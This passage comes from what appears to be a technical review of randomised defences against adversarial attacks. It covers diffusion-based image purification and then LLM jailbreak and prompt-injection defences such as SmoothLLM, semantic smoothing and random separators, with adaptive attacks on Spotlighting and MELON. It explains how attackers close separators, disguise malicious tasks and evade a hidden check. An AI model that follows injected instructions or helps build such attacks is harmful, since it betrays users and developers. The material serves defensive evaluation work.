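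*DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. Its attack adds a loss at intermediate steps of the chain. *ADBM* (2024) instead computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which saves a few intermediate results and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. With this gradient, PGD using many steps and random draws reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

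*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* concludes that these defences work mainly because their randomness lets them avoid effective attack directions, and that they can do little to remove a perturbation. Its evidence comes from tests against attackers who know the random draws, as they would if the defender fixed the seed.

### DiffHammer: ignoring the hopeless draws

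Wang, Fu and colleagues argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that EOT was limiting the attacks. EOT assumes that most draws share a weakness. Wang and colleagues instead divide the possible purifications of an image into the largest group that a single perturbation can fool and all the others. Gradients from the others point in different directions, and including them in the average pulls the attack away from the perturbation that works on the first group. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma.

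The same problem arose with the two perpendicular classifiers described earlier, where the averaged gradient led to a diagonal step that fooled neither. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the best perturbations for two groups of draws are far enough apart, EOT does worse than an attack on either group alone.

Their attack repeats four steps:

1. Purify the current image ten times, and record the loss and the classifier's gradient for each result.
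2. Estimate which further change would fool as many of the ten as possible, and how likely it is to fool each one.
3. Average the gradients, using these probabilities as weights, so that hopeless draws count for little.
4. Send the average back through one representative purification, blend it with the gradient from earlier steps, and change the image.

Backpropagating through one purification instead of ten takes about a tenth of the time. The table shows the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier classifies it correctly in all ten tries.

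| Attack | Average over ten draws | No error in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| AutoAttack with DiffAttack's loss | 57.60% | 33.79% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

Even without an attack, DiffPure got almost a quarter of the images wrong at least once in ten tries. Under DiffHammer, the classifier seems to get some images right on nearly every random draw and others wrong on most draws, because if it had the same 42.54% chance of being right on every image, it would get only about 0.02% of them right in all ten tries, and it got 22.66%.

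Against DiffPure, DiffHammer reached 90% of the strongest attack's effect within 20 steps, both when one error in ten tries counted as success and when results were averaged over random draws. PGD needed 112 steps on the first measure and did not reach that level within 150 steps on the second. This fits the theory, but there may be other explanations. DMI, an older attack that randomly transforms the image to make perturbations transfer better, left accuracy at 45.64% without sorting the draws.

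Wang and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of adversarially trained networks, as Nie and colleagues had recommended. This made one such network less robust. It had 60.0% robust accuracy by itself, but with DiffPure it averaged 51.8% under the strongest attack and withstood all ten tries on only about 35% of images.

### DiffBreak: correcting the gradients again

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients. Because of rounding, some called the diffusion model with slightly different time values in the forward and backward passes. Others ignored part of the input's influence in purifiers such as GDMP, where the input also guides the later steps. DiffHammer's code used a faulty version of Lee and Kim's shortened chain.

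With these errors corrected, Kassis and colleagues repeated the attacks on DiffPure. They also tested a version of the defence that purifies the image ten times and returns the majority answer.

| Attack on DiffPure | No error in ten tries, DiffHammer's code | No error in ten tries, corrected | Majority vote, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard full-gradient attack | 31.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
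| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The standard attack was PGD in the first column and AutoAttack in the others. DiffBreak's table gives 36.91% for the first entry, which is DiffHammer's figure for GDMP. Correct gradients roughly halved the number of surviving images, regardless of the attack.

Kassis and colleagues reject the gradient dilemma. They argue that an attack with accurate gradients acts on the diffusion model as well as the classifier, making the purifier produce misleading images. On this view, the draws do not fall into fixed groups and need not be sorted. Against the vote, DiffHammer gained only three images out of 256 over the standard attack, and on GDMP it did worse, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.8%.

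The dispute isn't fully settled. When the attacker needed only one error in ten tries, DiffHammer still beat the standard attack on DiffPure by seven points, or 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to chance, but a method that concentrates on the weakest draws should do best on this count. Their theorem shows that the attacker can influence the purifier, but not that one small perturbation can fool nearly every draw. The vote's 39% suggests that for many images the attacks found no such perturbation.

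MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the attacker's entire gradient runs through the guidance. The original evaluation lost that gradient and reported about 92% robust accuracy. With the gradient restored, robust accuracy fell to 26–28% under a vote, and 3–4% of images survived all 128 tries.

Kassis and colleagues then removed the per-pixel limit on changes. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through adjustable blurring filters and limits the change with a measure of perceived difference. Neighbouring pixels change together, so the noise added during purification hides the change less well. Even with voting, DiffPure and GDMP kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet. These figures are not comparable with those for the 8/255 limit, because the attacker can make larger changes. The weakness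 also extends beyond purification, as DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier fell to 0.78%.

### Judging the average classifier

Hill and colleagues had objected in 2020 to the way attackers count errors. Let T(x) be the random purified image and f the classifier. They treat the defence as an approximation of

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

the average of the classifier's scores over all possible purifications. F is deterministic, although every single run is random. If an image gets the right answer on average but the wrong one in an unlucky run, an evaluator who counts that run as a successful attack is measuring chance. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently right with about 150. Their own attack averages 15 runs per step and confirms each apparent success with 150.

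If the defender deploys this average, resubmitting an image gains the attacker almost nothing. But averaging also removes the usual case for randomness, because the attacker no longer has to guess a draw and EOT becomes an ordinary gradient attack on a fixed function, F. The defender must then show that F itself is robust. A fair count of errors does not show this if the attack used a poor gradient, as the BPDA attack on this defence may have done.

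Averaging also takes a lot of computation. With 150 runs of 1,500 steps, Hill and colleagues' defence needs 225,000 updates to classify one small image. A service that saves time by purifying each image only once is a different classifier from F, and F's accuracy overstates its protection. DiffBreak's table gives a rough idea of the difference, since the vote had 39.45% accuracy while only 17.19% of images survived ten separate tries.

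### Where purification stands

The best attacks on DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 leave about 39–43% accuracy averaged over random draws, 38% with a vote over ten draws, and 10% if a single error in ten tries counts as a success for the attacker. The 39% figure comes from a slower version of DiffHammer that backpropagates through all ten purifications. None of these attacks reduced the average or the vote to zero, whereas EOT reduced accuracy under random resizing to zero. But the adversarially trained network from 2017 has 44.04% accuracy on RobustBench without a diffusion model, and the best adversarially trained network there has 73.71%.

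Papers on newer purifiers often use stronger tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its defence with 200 steps of PGD, 20 draws per step and exact gradients. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) improves the image by repeated optimisation, combining the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. It reports that measured robust accuracy can be greatly inflated if the attack doesn't differentiate properly through this optimisation.

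*PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness by fixing the seed, which the attacker also knows. It reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of BPDA. Noise can't interfere with this attack, but BPDA still only approximates the gradient. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under an attack with a better gradient, so the new figure is weak evidence of robustness until someone attacks the purifier with its real gradient.

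Researchers have also begun to test purification for AI agents that read screenshots of web pages. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), when the attacker didn't know about the defence, accuracy on attacked web-shop pages was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. An attack that used BPDA for the compression and averaged over two draws of the noise cut these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%.

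### Voting across resolutions and layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), needs no diffusion model and passes each input through the network only once. It works in three stages:

1. Shrink the image to several resolutions, add noise to each copy, enlarge them to full size and add noise again. The code also varies contrast and colour at random. The network receives all the copies stacked together.
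2. Attach a small classifier to each of many layers, so that early and late layers all make a prediction.
3. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop any one layer or class from dominating.

CrossMax starts from the score that each layer l gives to each class c. It subtracts the layer's highest score, so that every layer's favourite class has 0. Call the result a(l, c). The final score of a class is then

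score(c) = third-highest a(l, c) over the layers − highest a(l, c) over the layers

The developers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, without adversarial training. They also pointed out that, unlike with most earlier defences, an attacker who starts from a blank image and changes it without limit produces an image that looks like the target class. Robust networks often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

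In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found strong signs of gradient masking. Their plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes, which largely disappeared once they fixed or averaged the random draws. To test the attack itself, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases.

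CrossMax caused much of the trouble because a class's final score depends on only two layers at a time (see the formula above), and a tiny change to the image can switch which two. The gradient therefore leaves out most of the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, with each row adding to the one before.

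| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more draws and steps, and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues used no new techniques. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax, a deterministic rule, so averaging over the noise alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it is. The blank-image test was also misleading, because ME-Net, the earlier defence that drops pixels and fills the gaps, had interpretable gradients too but little robustness.

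### A mistake in the attack

These are corrected figures. The first version of the attack paper reported accuracy close to zero because of an error that Fort (2025) identified in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the perturbation to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the change could grow to 16/255 after two rounds and 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error. In the new version, one program saves the attacked images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the defence.

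Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with correctly limited attacks, but calls the result preliminary. It comes from a larger ensemble that uses all 54 layers of its network, so it doesn't contradict the 13.6% for the smaller public version. It shows that the defence has some robustness, although far less than the 48% first claimed.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the classifier. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. The audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly agreed with the model. Two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had a recognisable meaning. The 90% ceiling mentioned earlier could account for errors on about one CIFAR-10 image in ten, but the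 defence failed on almost nine in ten.

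## Random changes to prompts and switching of language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, responds to a text called a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. In 2023, researchers began to defend against jailbreaks with methods from image classification, such as changing the input at random, taking a vote over several copies of it and switching randomly between models.

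The first target was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a suffix of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request. Like PGD, it uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix that works.

### Random typos and a vote

These suffixes are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, two open models of the time. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix could cut this to below 1%. Their defence uses this fragility:

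1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. In each copy, change q% of the characters at random, by replacing scattered characters, replacing an unbroken run of them or inserting new ones. The changes cover the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix might be.
3. Let the model answer every copy, and let a judge (a word filter or another model) decide which answers comply with a harmful request.
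4. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

To calculate how often this works, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails if at least k of its characters change and always works otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model. If the defence replaces M characters of the prompt, α is the probability that at least k of the changes fall within the suffix. The vote then stops the attack with probability

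Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. In their experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 10% the defence replaces 16 characters, about nine of which fall within the suffix. For k = 8, α is then about 0.78, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99% of the time.

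By the same formula, voting weakens the defence if α is small. If an attack survives the changes in 70% of copies, α is 0.3, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. To beat the vote, an attacker therefore needs a prompt that usually survives random typos.

With scattered replacements and more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With only two copies, the rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The typos also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With q = 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

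### What the guarantee assumes

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the success rate of GCG suffixes on Llama 2 fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. For scattered replacements it roughly followed

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Under the fitted curve, six changes are enough for ε = 5%. Ten copies are then more than enough to stop such attacks 95% of the time.

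This is more realistic, but the guarantee still covers only the attacks in the sample. Randomised smoothing for images covers every perturbation within a certain distance, however the attacker found it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from existing GCG suffixes, and an attacker who selects suffixes that resist typos would have a higher ε. Their threat model excludes an attacker who adapts the suffix to the altered copies.

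The stronger kind of guarantee would be hard to give for jailbreaks because they have no natural perturbation budget ε. An attacked photograph has to stay close to the original, but a jailbreak can be worded in any way that gets the harmful answer.

### Fluent attacks survive typos

Other jailbreaks are ordinary readable text. PAIR uses one language model to write a persuasive prompt and revise it based on the target's answer. AutoDAN improves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the most successful ones. A few typos hardly change the meaning of such a prompt, and a model that can interpret misspelt questions from ordinary users can also interpret a misspelt jailbreak.

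In Robey and colleagues' own tests, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, found that SmoothLLM gave no benefit against attacks that work through meaning, such as role-play. The average success rate of these attacks was 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.33% without any defence. On one model it was 14 points higher with SmoothLLM. The audit explains that α is close to zero for these attacks, so the vote only repeats what the model would have answered anyway.

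### Rewriting the prompt

A defender can respond to fluent attacks by changing the prompt's wording instead of its characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing the verbs to the past tense, using synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. The defended model answers all the rewritten copies, and the defence takes a vote as in SmoothLLM. A small trained network, called the policy, sets the probability of each kind of rewriting based on the prompt.

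Summarising a prompt may drop the fictional story that made a harmful request look acceptable, and correcting its spelling removes much of a GCG suffix. Rewriting also damages ordinary prompts less than typos do. On an instruction-following test, Vicuna scored 46.8% without a defence, 44.2% with semantic smoothing and 18.7% with SmoothLLM's scattered character replacements.

Ji and colleagues tested each defence on 50 harmful requests, using prepared and adaptive attacks. They made the prompts for the prepared attacks on the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one, while they ran the adaptive attacks directly against the defended model. The table shows the success rates.

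| Model and attack | Prepared: no defence | Prepared: SmoothLLM | Prepared: semantic | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: SmoothLLM | Adaptive: semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 100% | 46% | 20% | 76% | 48% | 34% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 100% | 56% | 26% | 90% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 2, PAIR | 86% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN | 76% | 10% | 0% | 36% | 28% | 18% |
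| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 92% | 60% | 28% | 52% | 36% | 20% |

Semantic smoothing did better than SmoothLLM in every row, but the adaptive attacks on Vicuna still succeeded on 34% and 42% of requests. The 2% for PAIR on Llama 2 is misleading because the version of PAIR used in the adaptive test was weak, succeeding on only 16% of requests even without a defence. The prepared prompts got past semantic smoothing 24% of the time, and an adaptive attacker could also use those.

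Choosing randomly between rewritings did not help by itself. When Ji and colleagues chose among the seven with equal probability, adaptive PAIR succeeded on 58% of requests to Vicuna. When they always summarised, it succeeded on 38%, close to the 34% with the trained policy. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from summarising, rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about which rewriting will come next.

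Rewriting prompts also gives attackers a new target, because the rewriting model reads their text just as the main model does. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most defences in this family need an auxiliary model to rewrite prompts or judge answers, which adds computation and may itself need defending. The paper's own method avoids rewriting by adding random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model.

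### Why hiding the gradient matters less

SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, because its output doesn't change smoothly when one character is swapped for another. Robey and colleagues ran their adaptive GCG attack on a differentiable stand-in that applies the smoothing to tokens, the word fragments a model reads, and then tried the resulting suffixes on the real defence. The suffixes were no stronger than those made for the undefended model, so Robey and colleagues concluded that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks. But a poor stand-in would give the same result, as the trained substitutes for BaRT's image transformations did. Tramèr and colleagues had treated a similar result for Mixup Inference as a reason to distrust the attack.

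Gradients are also less important for text than for images. PGD can move every pixel a little in the right direction, but words can't be changed by small amounts. GCG uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens, then has to test them by running the model on 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, about 256,000 runs for one suffix. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend searching in the text itself. PAIR, AutoDAN and human attackers do this, and they don't need gradients, only a way to see how well a prompt works.

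Such a search can handle random changes in the same way as EOT. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024) describes an attack that tests each candidate prompt on several random perturbations and keeps the candidates that work across them. The attack averages scores instead of gradients, so it doesn't need the defence to have a gradient. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) argues that only black-box attacks can adapt to a defence like SmoothLLM, but these attacks can still be effective, as adaptive PAIR succeeded against SmoothLLM at rates of up to 60% in the paper's tests.

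The defence makes each test take more computation, because a system with ten copies runs the model ten times per query. But in a hosted service the provider pays for those runs. Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computation falls on the attacker, comparing the 20 or fewer runs SmoothLLM uses with the 256,000 GCG uses. That advantage largely disappears against an attack like PAIR, which was introduced in a paper with "twenty queries" in its title.

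### Random markers around untrusted text

Prompt injection is a different attack, used against agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The developer tells the model to summarise a document, for example, but an attacker has hidden other instructions in the document, and the model follows those instead. Developers often put separators around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the closing separator can write it into the document, so that the text after it appears to come from the developer.

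Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose the separators at random for each request. Their method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), has a pool of 84 pairs and can also choose between differently worded instructions. If an attacker knows all n pairs and guesses one, the probability of success is

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · p

where p is the average probability that an attack works despite a wrong guess. They assume that a correct guess always works. For n = 84 and p = 5%, P is about 6.1%. An unlimited pool would only lower it to 5%, because the random choice has no effect on attacks that don't depend on the separator. Most of the remaining risk is in p, which Wang and colleagues estimated from a fixed set of attack texts.

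The test ran 1,200 attack texts five times each, for 6,000 attempts per model, against an agent that summarised documents. Attacks succeeded most often on Llama 3.3 (8.17%), followed by DeepSeek-V3 (4.28%), with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both just under 2%. Role-play attacks on Llama 3.3 succeeded 33.4% of the time. The test did not compare randomly chosen separators with a single well-chosen one, so it doesn't show how much the random choice contributed. The wording of the instructions clearly mattered a lot. In an earlier test on GPT-3.5 that used the same separators throughout, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five wordings and 95% with the worst.

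Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. A follow-up paper, *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026), tested more fixed attack texts on Llama 3.3. One, which combined disguised spelling with an urgent tone, got past the original pool in 88 of 100 runs. Another, which splits its instruction into parts, succeeded in 87% of 30 runs, although Wang and colleagues had measured 1.6% for that type of attack on the same model. The two tests scored success differently, but a gap this large suggests that the low averages depend heavily on the choice of attack texts.

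Dorzhiev and Liu improve the defence by generating a new pair of separators for every request from the time, a session number and a random value. A separator that leaks in one answer is therefore useless for the next request. This matters because the model repeated its separators every time an attack asked it to. The new separators also cut the success rate of the disguised text from 88% to 38%. On a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that may be due to chance.

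The drop from 88% to 38% is hard to attribute to unpredictability, because the attack text was the same in both tests and was not written to match any particular separator. Unlike the old separators, the new ones also have long random codes and explicit labels for the beginning and end, and Wang and colleagues had already found that long, labelled separators work better. A test with one fixed separator in the new style would show whether changing it for each request adds any protection against this attack.

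### Adaptive attacks on markers and secrets

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on PPA, but Nasr and colleagues attacked some of the defences most similar to it. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, not including SmoothLLM, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

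One of the 12, Spotlighting, uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. On a standard set of attacks against agents, the attack success rate was as low as 1%. A search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the attack text raised the rate to more than 95%, and human attackers found 265 successful attacks. Another prompt-based defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, failed at a similar rate. One successful attack on this defence presented the malicious task as a necessary step in the user's task. This kind of attack doesn't need to guess or close a separator, so it would probably work against random separators too.

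Keeping part of the defence secret did not help much either. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, they must have come from the untrusted text. On Llama 3.3, an attack that knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, because its search happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design. The attacker didn't need the exact wording of the hidden request, only that it asked for a summary, and told the model to behave differently if it was processing the text for one.

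### Random models and random settings

Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, applied the idea of a moving target to chatbots. Their system sends each question to eight language models and scores each answer for quality, minus a penalty for toxic language. It then randomly picks one of the answers that scored above a threshold.

Chen and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0%. But they tested only four attack prompts, and 37.5% means that three of the eight models gave a harmful answer to the most successful one. Over all four prompts, five of the 32 answers were harmful. To reach 0%, the filter had to remove all five before the random choice, so always returning the answer with the highest score would also have given 0%. They ran no adaptive test. An attacker could try to elicit harmful instructions in polite language, which a toxicity score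 may miss. The system also needs eight answers for every question, so it takes more computation than a randomised ensemble.

A later defence keeps one model and varies how it chooses each token. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. The temperature setting makes this draw more or less random, and the top-k and top-p settings limit it to the most likely tokens. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, use harmful requests to test 3,990 combinations of these three settings and a length limit, and give each combination a probability based on the results. For every question, the system draws a combination according to these probabilities and randomly picks one of several rephrased versions of the general instructions.

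As written, the procedure lowers the probability of settings under which the model refused a harmful request, although a defender would want to use those settings more often. Either the description is wrong or the defence works for some other reason.

They tested five small open models against four attacks. Without any defence, the attacks' average success rate was 9% or less on four of the models, which left little to improve. On the fifth, Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training, the average fell from 33% to 15% with the defence. Another table in the paper lists the same four success rates for the defended Dolphin model but matches them to different attacks, so only the average is clear.

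The most useful result comes from a comparison of the full defence with two simpler versions on Dolphin:

| Attack | One fixed setting | Random settings | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 64% | 66% | 32% |
| AutoDAN | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| GCG | 52% | 48% | 16% |
| DeepInception, a nested-story attack | 56% | 46% | 0% |

Random settings did no better on average than a fixed one, with success rates of 49% and 50.5%. The gain appeared only when Chen and colleagues also selected the settings and instructions in advance. As with the seven rewritings, the set of options mattered more than the random choice among them. Varying the settings may even help an attacker who can resubmit a prompt, because some jailbreaks that fail under one combination work under another.

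Chen and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack that tells the model to avoid the apology their setup procedure uses to recognise refusals. They report a 0% success rate for GCG and AutoDAN on Llama 2, but in their main test both attacks had also scored 0% on that model without any defence.

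## Too little randomness, or a model trained to ignore it

Most random defences have turned out weaker than their designers reported, but each successful attack was aimed at one particular defence. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found two general reasons why randomly transforming the input fails. Many of these defences have too little randomness to disturb even ordinary PGD. Others have enough, but their designers then train the network to stay accurate under the random transformations, and this removes the protection.

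### The same attacks without averaging

By 2022, EOT had become the standard way to attack a random defence. Gao and colleagues tested whether attackers needed it by rerunning five attacks by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues. They used the original code but only one random draw per step, and in some cases they also changed the number or size of the steps. The table compares the attacks by the number of gradients they compute per image (steps times draws per step).

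| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| SAP | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise test for adversarial images | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

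Only the first two defences transform the input at random before classifying it. The fourth keeps only the largest signals in each layer and has no randomness of its own, but the attacker added random noise to get a usable gradient. The fifth adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's answer is suspiciously stable. The SAP result is doubtful because the rerun copied the 2018 settings, and Dhillon and Carlini later found that those settings made the pruning too mild. Averaging had also made a large difference against ME-Net, which is not among the five.

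In a separate test, Gao and colleagues rotated each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees and allowed the attacker 50 gradients per image, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Ten steps with five draws each fooled the network on every image, as did fifty steps with one draw each. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong class, both versions succeeded 99.0% of the time. The attacks succeeded even though there are infinitely many possible angles, so the number of possible draws is evidently a poor guide to how much they disturb an attack.

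### How small steps average over the draws

Even with one draw per step, PGD uses many draws over a whole attack. Each step moves a pixel value by α in the direction that suits the current draw. As long as the pixel value stays within the budget, its total change after n steps is

α · Σ sign(gᵢ), for i = 1 to n

where gᵢ is the gradient for that pixel value on the i-th draw. Moves that suit half the draws and hurt on the other half tend to cancel, while moves that suit most draws add up.

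The step size determines how many draws contribute to the result. Suppose raising a pixel value helps the attacker on 60% of draws, and the value can change by at most 8/255. With steps of 2/255, the value reaches its upper limit after four more steps up than down, which takes just under 20 steps on average. A few unlucky draws can then push it back below its starting value. With steps of 0.1/255, reaching the limit takes 80 more steps up than down, or about 400 steps in total, so the result reflects hundreds of draws.

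This fits the reruns, in which the attacks on the last two defences in the table used steps of 0.1/255, and the attack on cropping succeeded after Gao and colleagues cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. For the discontinuous activations, the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also reports that small steps without averaging lowered accuracy at almost the same rate per gradient computed as larger steps with averaging.

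But small steps average the signs of the gradients, not the gradients. In the earlier example with two swapped pixels, the steps for the two draws cancel however small they are, so the attacker still needs EOT. Small steps can replace EOT only if the gradient at enough of the pixels has the same sign in most draws.

They also don't explain the result for random resizing. That attack kept its original step size of 0.1, which is larger than the whole permitted range if the budget of 8/255 uses the same scale. In that case, as with the attack on HRS, nothing would accumulate from one step to the next. The gradients for different sizes and positions must therefore be so similar that using one of them works nearly as well as using the average.

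### When averaging does help

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of randomness to find out when EOT helps. Against the noise step from BaRT alone, 100 gradients were enough for nearly 100% success, whether the attacker used ten steps of ten draws or a hundred steps of one. They then attacked ImageNet networks defended by randomised smoothing, aiming for a chosen wrong class. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, plain PGD worked well if it ran for longer. With 0.5, sixteen times the perturbation budget, EOT did better for the same computation. EOT with a hundred steps of ten draws succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for plain PGD with a thousand steps of one draw.

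The step sizes may partly explain that gap. Plain PGD did better with smaller steps, but the smallest in this comparison was 0.5/255, five times the size that had worked in two of the reruns. The tuned chain of 14 transformations is a clearer case of a defence with enough randomness to stop ordinary attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues gained most against it from momentum, which explicitly averages over past steps.

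Later tests fit this pattern. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against a defence that uses random draws at prediction time, and takes this as evidence that the ordinary gradients are reliable. Averaging helps much more against diffusion purifiers, whose draws differ much more. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 20 steps of PGD left DiffPure with 69.04% accuracy when the attack used one draw per step and 55.96% when it used ten. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that attacks made on a purifier transferred much better with five draws per step than with one, but only slightly better with ten than with five. These two comparisons kept the number of steps fixed, so the attacks that averaged over more draws also computed more gradients.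 They therefore don't show how plain PGD would do with the same computation.

Gao and colleagues recommend that evaluators try ordinary attacks before EOT, because a paper that uses only EOT to break a defence gives the impression that simpler attacks would have failed. They do not advise against EOT itself.

### A one-dimensional example

A defence with a lot of randomness makes an ordinary network inaccurate, so its designers usually retrain the network on randomly transformed images. The aim is invariance, meaning that the network gives the same answer whichever transformation the defence draws:

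F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t and every input x

If a network meets this condition exactly, the defence does nothing, because an attacker can ignore the transformation and attack F directly. Gao and colleagues argue that partial invariance removes part of the protection, and they prove it in a simple case.

Each input is a single number x. Half the inputs belong to the class +1 and follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The other half belong to the class −1 and have mean −1. The attacker may move x by up to ε. Without a defence, the best classifier returns the sign of x. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ², so it shifts the inputs as well as scattering them. There are then three defended classifiers:

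1. With untrained noise, the classifier still returns the sign of x + θ, so its boundary is in the wrong place.
2. Retraining moves the boundary to match the shift, and the classifier returns the sign of x + θ − 1.
3. Voting repeats the second classifier on many draws and returns the majority answer. With enough draws this is simply the sign of x, so the vote gives the same answers as the undefended classifier.

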